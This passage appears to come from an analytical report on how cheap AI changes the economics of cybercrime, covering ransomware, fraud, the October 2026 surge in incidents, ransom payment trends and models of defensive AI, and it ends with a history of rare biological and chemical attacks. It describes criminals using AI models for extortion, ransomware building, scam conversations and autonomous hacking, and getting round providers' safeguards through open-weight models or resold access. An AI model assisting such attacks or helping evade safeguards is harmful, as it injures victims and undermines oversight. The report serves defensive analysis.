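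Searching for blackmail material was much less efficient. The archive covered 150 employees, and the search cost roughly $20 to $50 per person. An attacker could afford that for one rich victim, but would have spent thousands of dollars to find one affair among ordinary people, and would still have had to persuade that person to pay.

These prices are falling quickly. GPT-4o mini cost less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, and was better at finding passwords. Carlini and colleagues cite research showing that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold over three years, depending on the task. After a fall of that size, a $3,000 search would cost between about $3 and $330. At $3, a criminal could afford to search the mail of people with very little money.

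Language models make mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues think this matters less to criminals than to most users. If 10 per cent of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about 10 per cent of the takings. This holds only if a failed attack does the attacker no further harm. A clumsy attempt inside a company's network can alert its defenders, and the attacker may then lose access that took days to get.

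In the research prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a language model carried out the whole middle of an attack, from examining the files on a computer to writing a ransom note that mentioned them. One run would have cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. The gang in the earlier example pays about $50 for an hour of work, including overheads, so a run that saved it an hour would pay for itself about 70 times over.

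However, the $0.70 covers only part of an attack. The prototype starts on a computer the attacker can already access, does not spread to other machines, and stops before any negotiation or payment. The stages it omits account for much of the work in the estimate by Murray and colleagues, and for most of the failures.

### Persuading people to pay

The gang could increase its income most by getting more victims to pay. Getting into every network it targets, instead of 60 per cent of them, would raise its income by two thirds, while getting every victim to pay would more than triple it.

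The security experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much AI could help ransomware gangs extort victims. Some thought it could find more damaging material in the stolen files, or make threats more persuasive when the criminals write poor English. Others said that many companies decide whether to pay as a matter of policy, and that the police have professional negotiators who are far better than an AI system. Some also thought gangs already ask for about as much as a victim can afford, and that asking for more could put the company out of business.

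AI may change fraud more than ransomware, because most of the work in fraud is conversation. Romance-baiting, for example, is a slow courtship that ends in a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that the people who write the messages are often victims of trafficking or coercion, held in compounds where each keeps up dozens of conversations. In the study, participants chatted for seven days with human operators and an AI agent, without being told that AI was involved. They trusted the AI agent more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent who complied with a human operator's.

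Complying with a request in an experiment is very different from handing over one's savings, so the gap may be smaller in real fraud. But an AI agent that was only as good as a human operator would still change the economics. Herley explains absurd scam emails as a way to put off doubtful people, who would waste the scammer's time if they replied. If one person in 100 who replies will eventually pay, and each wasted conversation costs $50 in labour, the scammer must gain $4,950 from each victim to break even. If AI reduces the cost of a conversation to 50 cents, the figure falls to $49.50. The scammer then no longer needs an absurd story, so fraudulent emails could become more plausible and draw replies from people who would have ignored the old ones.

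AI can also imitate a particular person. CNN reported in 2024 that a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. The method can work, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it fails.

### Getting the money out

In their own test set-up, Carlini and colleagues also had a model operate a bank's website from inside a customer's session, and it transferred $500 at a cost of about $3. On the real site, the bank would have asked the customer for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient. Even without that check, the thief would have needed a money mule, and AI can help recruit mules but not keep each one usable for longer.

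Ransomware gangs have other costs that AI does not reduce. The group that supplies the ransomware takes its share, and services that disguise where cryptocurrency came from charge another 1 to 3 per cent. If AI did all the work of the gang in the earlier example for free, tools and servers would still cost $300 per attempt at 200 attempts a year. The smallest ransom worth seeking would be $12,500, one sixth of the original figure. Many very small businesses and most individuals would still not be worth attacking this way.

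### What AI companies have caught criminals doing

Criminals have already used AI at several of these stages. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal had Claude examine the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. This resembles the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues had described a few months earlier. Anthropic also found someone with little technical skill who had used Claude to build ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

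OpenAI has published similar reports about scammers who use ChatGPT to translate and write messages. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as scammers used it to run one. Victims can get the same inexpensive help from AI as attackers, though mostly against fraud that depends on conversation.

Both companies see only their own users and report only those they catch. The cases show what some criminals found worth trying, but measuring uplift requires knowing what the same people would have achieved without AI, which the cases don't show.

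### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray and colleagues, in a study led by researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate that difference for whole attacks. For each of nine scenarios, they estimated the four factors in their equation, first without AI and then with the best models of late 2025.

| Attack | Attacker | Change in expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
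| Invoice fraud by email | An amateur | Largest rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Rise |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Rise |
| Denial of service | A gang of about ten | Rise |
| Ransomware against small companies | A gang of about ten | Rise |
| Ransomware against large companies | A gang of about ten | Fall |
| Disrupting a regional electricity company | A state-level organisation | Rise |
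| Disrupting a major electricity company | A state-level organisation | Rise |
| Spying on a weapons manufacturer | A leading state | Fall |

Human experts estimated only one of these scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a *Delphi* exercise, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. For each question, the researchers named a task from one of two standard tests of hacking ability and asked, for example, how many gangs of this kind there would be if an AI system could do everything up to that level of difficulty. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a lowest and highest plausible value for each of the 50 estimates.

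That was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. In the scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, the study understates the effect of AI on them.

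The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but such attackers could stop using a tool that did not help. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates and left out some of the very high values, which lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues divided the increase in harm among the four factors and found that a factor that accounted for most of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract police attention and require more servers.

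That last result seems to conflict with the idea that profit-seeking attackers respond strongly to lower costs, but the study's method could hide such a response. The researchers linked each factor to the AI system's ability, but not to the other factors. In the table at the start of this section, halving the work per attempt raises the gang's profit fivefold, which would surely tempt other people to form gangs. An expert's estimate of the number of gangs includes this effect only if the expert thinks of it.

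Late-2025 AI improved the chance of success (efficacy uplift) in seven of the nine scenarios, all except data theft and spying. The number of attacks (volume uplift) rose most for invoice fraud and data theft, two of the crimes that need the least skill and money. Target uplift was harder to detect. AI brought more gangs into attacking small companies but hardly any more into attacking large ones, and successful attacks on small companies also grew faster. This pattern fits the calculation of the smallest worthwhile ransom. Results for electricity companies were mixed, because more attackers went after the large ones, especially with future AI, but successful attacks on the small ones grew more.

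### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is mathematical, since a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some said the main barrier was acceptance by other criminals. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. The counterargument was that victims are less likely to pay a gang they have never heard of.

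Even without AI, the number of gangs is very uncertain. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 affiliates worldwide, then estimated what share worked in teams of ten, attacked companies of the right size, both encrypted and stole data, and got in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs, with a range from one to 40. If each of the ten made 200 attempts a year, the total would be 2,000. Using the lowest estimates of both numbers gives 75 attempts a year, and using the highest gives 20,000. If an AI system doubled the number of attempts, the increase would be hard to notice within a range that wide.

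One objection to the method is that it would be better to describe an AI system to the experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. They could then account for things the equation leaves out, such as many new attackers taking up a profitable crime, or companies spending more on security as their losses grow. A fixed equation also hides disagreement about how the steps fit together, which must exist if experts agree about every step but not about the total.

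Narrow questions are easier to think about and make it more likely that everyone is imagining the same attack. They also show which step an expert thinks AI will change, which someone deciding where to spend money on defence needs to know. They seem better suited to estimating an attack's chance of success, because each step is a fairly well-defined technical problem. Direct questions may work better for estimating the number of attacks, which depends on how attackers and defenders react to each other. A fair test would ask the same experts both kinds of question and compare their answers with later losses.

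Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and they held defences constant. If companies also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, an attack's chance of success could fall even as the number of attempts rises.

### Free models and the price of access

All of these estimates assume that criminals can use the AI system without restriction, but they may have to get past safeguards first. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on their own computers, so they can train them to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A criminal who relies on such a model pays the advertised price plus the cost of evading the safeguards and of losing accounts, possibly mid-attack. Murray and colleagues suggest that modellers could account for safeguards by multiplying their estimates by the chance that an attacker gets full access.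 They left out this adjustment because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of the time.

*Open-weight* models remove most of these extra costs. Their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable hardware can use them and no company can cut off access. Raz and colleagues used only open-weight models in their prototype, partly because companies suspend customers who make this kind of request. They note that small open-weight models can cut the cost of a run from $0.70 to almost nothing. That saving hardly matters to a gang that spends $1,800 on an attempt. Reliable access is worth much more, because a gang can build its business around it.

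The best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, according to the research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). If that gap holds, safeguards on a new closed model delay criminals' cheap access to its abilities by about half a year. Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of criminal use would prevent most of the harm during those months but very little afterwards, when an open-weight model can do the same work.

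The delay is still useful, because defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before most criminals have anything as good. Large companies with security teams can do a lot in six months, but the developers of rarely used software may do nothing. Carlini and colleagues got a reply from only one such developer.

The lag is also measured in tests, and criminals may take longer to put the models to use. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, which a small gang would have to rent from a company that can also close its account. Smaller models run on cheap machines but are further behind. That gap hardly matters for simple work such as writing emails or searching files for passwords, which models from 2024 and 2025 could already do.

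## Whether attacks have risen as AI made them cheaper

If profit-seeking attackers respond strongly to cost, cheap AI should lead to more attacks, mostly on victims who were not worth attacking before. Autumn 2026 is a test of this, because hacking tools that need little human help were free and easy to find by then.

### Black October

Security firms call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in breaches that month. Many put the rise at 30 to 100 per cent over either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. The figures below come from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carried the Reuters story.

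| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks | Tripled | A year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | A year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two thirds | A year earlier or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | A year earlier |
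| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% | A year earlier |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | A year earlier |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat | A year earlier |
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Fivefold rise | Not given |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold rise | Not given |

Among the 11 firms that counted attacks or incidents, the median rise was about two thirds. Calls and requests rose much more, but probably overstate the change because some customers call only to ask whether they are at risk, and a victim that one firm turns away will call others. Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. But incident counts may understate the rise at firms with no spare staff, because those firms cannot take on more cases.

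Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, is wary of the idea that hackers with AI are overwhelming defenders. Rapid7 recorded a sharp rise in minor intrusions, but the number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23 per cent more hours, which suggests each case took more work.

Rapid7's figures fit the idea that cost limits attacks. In the power-law model, lower costs make it profitable to attack less valuable targets, so minor incidents should become more common while the number of severe ones changes little. But the figures are evidence against the view that AI has made attackers much better at breaking into well-defended companies.

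Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use programs in which an AI model finds and exploits weaknesses largely by itself. Security testers originally designed these programs to check defences. The best known is Artex. Attackers run them on cheap open-weight models, or on closed models through access bought from illegal resellers.

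According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and the AI tools do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do. The tools work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. That is close to a pure fall in cost, so the rise in attacks suggests that cost had been limiting their number. But the rise is described only as "marked", which is too imprecise to calculate how much attacks increase for a given fall in cost.

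Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At the October pace, a full month would produce about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring rate. Some reports may share a cause, since one breach at a supplier can affect many of its customers.

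The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. According to Newsweek, it added on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. These warnings confirm that such attacks happen, but not how many there are or how many would have happened without AI.

### The claim that AI is behind 84 per cent of ransomware

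The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The article draws on Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey of IT and security staff by a company that sells protection for login systems. CBS News reported that 84 per cent of the victims surveyed had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI, whereas Semperis said that 84 per cent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

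The share of companies hit by AI-assisted ransomware is different from the share of attacks that involved AI. A company that suffers five attacks counts as a victim of AI-assisted ransomware even if AI played a part in only one of them. The difference could be large, because 69 per cent of respondents said ransomware attackers had targeted them more than once in the past year.

"In some way" could cover anything from an email translated with a chatbot to a break-in that an AI system carried out by itself. Semperis also reports that 40 per cent of respondents had been victims of an "AI-based" attack. Attackers had targeted at least 69 per cent of respondents, so if the 84 per cent figure applied to everyone targeted, at least 58 per cent of respondents should have faced an attack that used AI. Either "AI-based" has a narrower meaning than "in some way", or Semperis counts only some of the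 targeted companies as victims.

Victims also have little way of knowing what tools an attacker used, because they see only the ransom note, the locked files and whatever traces remain in their records. A fluent email might come from an AI system or from a criminal who writes well. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65 per cent of victims said that AI had made the attack more effective, but they would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI to be able to tell. Proofpoint sells security products too. Fear of AI attacks helps both companies' sales, so neither has much reason to choose a strict definition.

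*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports that grades the evidence for AI use in each case, gives a much stricter count. It lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so part of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

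Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not measure AI's effect on the number of attacks. If every gang started using AI to write its ransom notes but attacked no more often than before, every attack would count as AI-assisted even though AI had not increased their number.

### Other explanations for the rise

On 21 October, European governments took websites offline because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the security company Armadin then spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work, while customers asked whether they were exposed.

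A flaw in common software can cause a surge in attacks without any help from AI. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the ransomware group Akira carried out a record number of attacks in July and August 2025 by exploiting one vulnerability. AI did help to find the PHP flaws, but a new flaw mainly raises the chance of success against many websites at once rather than making each attempt cheaper. The PHP flaws also cannot explain the whole rise, because the NCSC dates it to September and Rapid7 describes a climb lasting all year.

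A consultant at GuidePoint told Sabin that ransomware gangs had also just returned from a summer lull. Cisco compared October 2026 with the average for 2026, which does not account for such seasonal changes the way a comparison with October 2025 does.

Incident counts also mix attackers with different motives. A spy agency chooses targets based on what its government wants to know, so lower costs may affect it less than they affect a criminal. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), based on cases from the company's ransomware-negotiation business, Coveware, notes that extortionists who work alone may want attention or have a political cause, in addition to wanting money.

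The most serious problem is that attacks were already increasing. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) reports that ransomware gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. If incidents of all kinds had kept growing at that pace, most of the typical two-thirds rise at the surveyed firms would have happened without the new tools. Criminals were already using AI in 2025, so the earlier growth may partly reflect AI, but it has other possible causes.

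The security firms in the Reuters survey have an interest in reporting a surge. Sophos and Huntress have the same interest but reported none, which makes their figures more credible than most. The rise is still hard to dismiss, because the NCSC and Japan's regulator saw it too. The evidence from autumn 2026 therefore supports the idea that profit-seeking attackers respond to lower costs, but it doesn't show whether a 10 per cent fall in cost leads to 2 per cent more attacks or 30 per cent more.

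### Data that would measure the response

To estimate how strongly the number of attacks responds to their cost, researchers would need to count attempts, including failed ones, know what each attempt costs, and compare them with attacks whose cost had not changed. Decoy computers could provide the count, since they record every attempt to break into them, whether or not it would have worked on a real company.

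Suppose AI cuts the cost of attacks on websites by 10 per cent and does not change the cost of another kind of attack. Website attacks then rise by 32 per cent and the others by 20 per cent. Relative to the others, website attacks have risen by only 10 per cent (1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10), so the elasticity is about 1, rather than the 3.2 implied by the raw increase. Even this estimate would be too high if some criminals had switched from the other attacks to websites, because switching would have slowed the growth of those other attacks.

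Police action could provide a natural experiment. If police closed a large illegal reseller of AI access, researchers could measure how much prices rose at other resellers and how much attacks fell. Nobody could measure the booter closures as a change in price, but resellers charge for access, so researchers could in principle record their prices before and after a closure.

Data on the market for access to hacked companies now allow a crude estimate of how demand responds to price. According to The Record, the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to sellers in 2025, the same as in previous years. If buyers spent the same total at the lower price, they bought about 3.2 times as much access. The quantity would then have risen by the same factor as the price fell, which is an elasticity of 1.

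However, access is only part of the cost of an attack. If access makes up half the cost, the fall in its price reduced the total by about a third. A tripling of attacks would then imply an elasticity of about 2.8. That assumes every purchase led to an attack, which is unlikely. Darkweb IQ, which collected the prices, describes a glut of cheap access that is hard to use, so the average price may have fallen partly because the quality of the access fell.

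Useful access can still be expensive. Veeam reports that in 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15 per cent of any ransom, and later 25 per cent, for access to the broadcaster's network. On a $1 million ransom, those shares would be worth $150,000 and $250,000.

### More attacks, but no more ransom

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025. That is 8 per cent less than the $892 million now known for 2024, which matches the title of Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026). But Chainalysis always finds more payments later, and its first count for 2024 was $813 million. Payments rose by about 1 per cent between the first counts for the two years. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent, so payments per claimed attack fell by about a third.

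One possible explanation is that attacks became cheaper, but the rise in the median ransom payment from $12,738 to $59,565 doesn't fit it. In the power-law model, average takings per attack are always the same multiple of the attack's cost, because lower costs make poorer victims worth attacking. The model therefore implies that the cost of an attack fell by a third in 2025, which should have lowered the typical ransom too. The Record attributes the higher median to more gangs focusing on larger victims.

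The other explanation is that more victims refuse to pay, and several sources support it.

| Source | Whom it covers | Earlier share paying | Latest share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's own cases | 36% (second quarter of 2024) | 19% (second quarter of 2026) |
| The Record, citing Chainalysis | Victims of claimed attacks | Not given | 28% (2025) |
| Semperis | Organisations in its survey | 78% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
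| Proofpoint | Organisations in its survey | Not given | 54% (2026) |

The levels differ widely, probably because some sources survey companies while others count cases or trace payments. Veeam warns that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. But the share has fallen in both sources that track it over time, and Chainalysis calls its 28 per cent a record low.

A change of this size can turn a small gang's profit into a loss. The ten-member gang in the earlier example made $120,000 a year when 30 per cent of threatened victims paid. If only 19 per cent paid, it would collect an average of 3.8 payments a year and lose $56,000. If AI then halved the work in each attempt, so that the gang could attack twice as many companies, it would make a profit of $248,000 even with 19 per cent paying. Attacks can therefore increase while victims become less willing to pay, as long as the cost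 of each attack falls fast enough.

### Why fewer victims pay

In February 2024, police took down LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, and found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains that many advisers had assumed LockBit would keep such promises to protect its future income. In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second group turned out to have samples of the data.

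Promises to delete stolen data matter more now because gangs increasingly steal data without encrypting anything. Victims who pay for a decryption key can test it at once, but they can't confirm that every copy of a stolen file is gone. Extortion based on data theft alone seldom works. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers stole data without encrypting it. AI helps most with this kind of extortion because it can cheaply search stolen files for secrets.

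New gangs may make victims less willing to pay any gang. S-RM, a company that helps hacked organisations, dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Attackers working alone or in very small groups accounted for 17 per cent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 per cent in the first. Newcomers have no record of keeping promises, and each broken promise gives later victims another reason to refuse payment. If AI brings in many newcomers, it could reduce what every gang earns, an effect the simple power-law model leaves out.

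Some victims still pay very large sums. The average payment in Coveware's cases almost tripled in the second quarter, to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. A group called Silent Ransom caused much of the difference by threatening to publish law firms' files. Its members telephone employees and pretend to be IT support, which AI can help with. Some have also walked into offices, which AI can't do for them, and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

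Coveware's cases don't show the predicted move towards smaller victims either. Its median victim had 750 employees in the second quarter, 50 per cent more than in the first, and the share of victims with more than 10,000 employees rose from 14 to 19 per cent. But a very small business may never hire a negotiator such as Coveware, so these cases could leave out the victims that cheap AI has made worth attacking.

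### Too busy to collect

One of the companies that called Sygnia on 29 October was an American firm that a ransomware gang was extorting. The firm eventually agreed to pay. According to Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, the gang replied that it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity.

This is one anecdote from a company that benefits from stories about a surge. It is still striking, because a gang's most valuable victims are those who want to pay. The most likely explanation is that the gang had made breaking in much faster but had not sped up the work that follows. Someone has to read the stolen files, set a price, answer the victim, check the payment and help restore the data.

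A gang whose negotiators can handle eight victims a month can't extort 16 unless it hires more people or automates the negotiations. But if it breaks into 16 companies, it can pick the eight richest, which would increase its average ransom without increasing the number of victims who pay. This might help explain why gangs have moved towards larger companies while their tools have become cheaper.

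Coveware describes an earlier case of the same weakness. In January 2020, a gang probably based in China stopped answering for several weeks during a negotiation. It later blamed a virus that had made its whole team ill, and said it could not continue without those still sick. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse until the COVID-19 pandemic began.

AI may loosen this limit too. Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, says some gangs already use chatbots for the early stages of negotiation. He expects more ransomware groups in 2027, and expects large groups to take over small ones for their technology or affiliates (Coker, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, 2026). If that happens, gangs will have less trouble negotiating with many victims at once.

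Laundering now seems to limit ransomware less than one might expect. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is about 100 times the known ransomware payments. Chinese-language laundering networks alone handled $16.1 billion, and within a few years they grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets to nearly 1,800, so even a large rise in ransoms would take up little of their capacity.

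Police and governments have tried to make ransomware attacks harder at several stages. In May 2025, police in an international operation called Endgame arrested leaders of groups that make the malicious software used early in attacks. Governments also sanctioned or indicted people who run laundering services and companies that rent servers to criminals. Chainalysis credits such actions with breaking up large gangs, but many small independent gangs replaced them, some with software so poor that victims can unlock their files without paying. Claimed attacks rose by half that year, so these actions evidently did not reduce the total, though it might have risen more without them.

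### How defenders' AI changes the return

Defenders can use AI too, and attacking stops being profitable if they block enough attempts. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, give the condition:

share of attempts blocked > 1 − cost of an attempt ÷ takings from a success

The gang in the earlier example spends $1,800 on each attempt and keeps $80,000 when a victim pays. It loses money if more than 97.75 per cent of its attempts fail. About 97 per cent do, so its attacks are only narrowly profitable. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $900, the gang can break even with a failure rate of about 98.9 per cent. Defenders then have to halve the share of attempts that succeed to cancel out the saving, much as in Ebel and Mitra's model.

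That condition treats the quality of the defence as fixed, but attackers study defences and look for ways round them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this into a model in which attackers and defenders both invest in AI:

chance of a breach = *q* × *h* / (*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × (1 + *D*))

Here *q* is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, *h* is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and *D* is the protection the defender gets from AI. The attacker's AI raises *h* and also reduces *D*, because the attacker uses it to find ways round that particular defence. Bono calls the share of protection lost this way the adversarial discount. The numbers in the table are invented.

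| | *h* | *D* | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Only the attacker uses AI | 2 | 0 | 18% |
| Only the defender uses AI | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| Both do, and the defence keeps its full strength | 2 | 2 | 7% |
| Both do, and the attacker's AI halves the protection | 2 | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, both sides have paid for AI and the chance of a breach is the same as before. The defender still needed AI, because without it the chance would have been 18 per cent.

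The outcome depends on the size of the discount. If the attacker's AI weakens the defence only a little, a moderate investment by the defender makes AI attacks unprofitable, and the attacker goes back to conventional methods. If it weakens the defence a lot, both sides keep spending heavily. Bono derives these outcomes mathematically and does not estimate the discount from data, so we cannot tell from the model which is happening now.

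The model also shows why it helps to share warnings between systems. A large company has to protect its email, cloud storage, laptops and many other possible ways in. Let *R* be the effect of a little more attacking AI on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of a little more defensive AI. Below 1, defensive AI has the larger effect. If the company has a fixed capacity to examine warnings and splits it evenly among *N* systems, then at the start of the contest

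*R* = *R*₁ × *N* / (1 + *g* × (*N* − 1))

where *R*₁ is the ratio for a company with one system, and *g* measures how far a warning on one system helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 to 1. If *R*₁ is 0.5 and the company has ten systems, *R* is 5 when warnings are not shared at all, 0.9 when *g* is one half, and 0.5 when they are fully shared.

The NCSC describes current AI hacking tools as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. An attack that touches many systems gives a company more chances to notice it, if someone recognizes that the alerts are related.

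Sharing warnings between companies would help for the same reason, but Bono argues that companies will do too little of it because each bears the cost of sharing while others get most of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private protection, some of which only diverts attackers to other targets. Bono adds this economic argument to the model without proving it formally. If it is right, the fall in attacks that a company measures on itself can overstate the fall in attacks overall.

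### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. It found that defenders had used AI widely to detect threats but rarely to repair flaws. At the time, most AI attacks on software existed only in research, while AI-assisted fraud was already common. The NCSC's reports from autumn 2026 show that AI attacks on software have since spread well beyond research. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, also expects attackers to gain more at first, because AI systems that defend a network by themselves are not yet reliable enough.

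Others think AI could reduce attackers' advantage in the right conditions. Bono cites two works that make this case and argues that it holds when attackers cannot weaken defences much and defenders share warnings well. Guo and colleagues also think the balance could eventually favour defenders if they make a coordinated effort, for example by designing software to be secure from the start and getting new models before attackers do.

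Much of the disagreement is about how quickly defenders can act on what AI finds. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, while a defender has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and install it on every affected machine, often without shutting down the business. Defenders are also short of staff. Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations one consultant could once handle now need five to 20 people.

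The answer may also differ between victims. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so a company that repairs flaws within days may gain more from AI than it loses. A small business that never updates its website doesn't benefit from AI that finds the site's flaws, and is now cheaper to attack.

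## Why few attackers have sought mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons

Biological and chemical attacks are so rare that most of what analysts know about the people who attempt them comes from a handful of cases.

### The main cases

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. It recruited scientists from among Japan's most able graduates, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026). It also tried to use a biological toxin and failed. Bergen puts the deaths on the subway at 13, and other counts range from 12 to 14. According to Righetti, Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, or more than $4 million for each person it killed on the subway. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11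 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people.

Some attackers did not want many deaths. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, poisoned local people to keep them from voting in an election, but killed nobody. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, in CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), use the case to show that bioterrorists do not always want to kill. They think the 2001 anthrax letters were also meant at least partly to cause fear and disruption. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories.

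Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City. It used crude chlorine weapons dozens of times against Iraqi and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, but at much lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not.

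Several would-be attackers have tried to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Bergen describes cases in Britain in 2003, in Cologne in 2018 and in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of these plotters managed to use the ricin.

A few other events may have been worse, but their causes or death tolls are in doubt. NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, mentions the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people and may have been sabotage. It also mentions a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia that caused hundreds of casualties.

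Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 546 people known to have died from the effects of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in attacks by terrorists and insurgents since 1990. The true number is probably higher, because public sources give no death toll for 28 of the attacks. By comparison, three conventional attacks in Madrid, Beslan and London in 2004 and 2005 killed 582 people in total, according to figures in *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023).

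### What incident databases count

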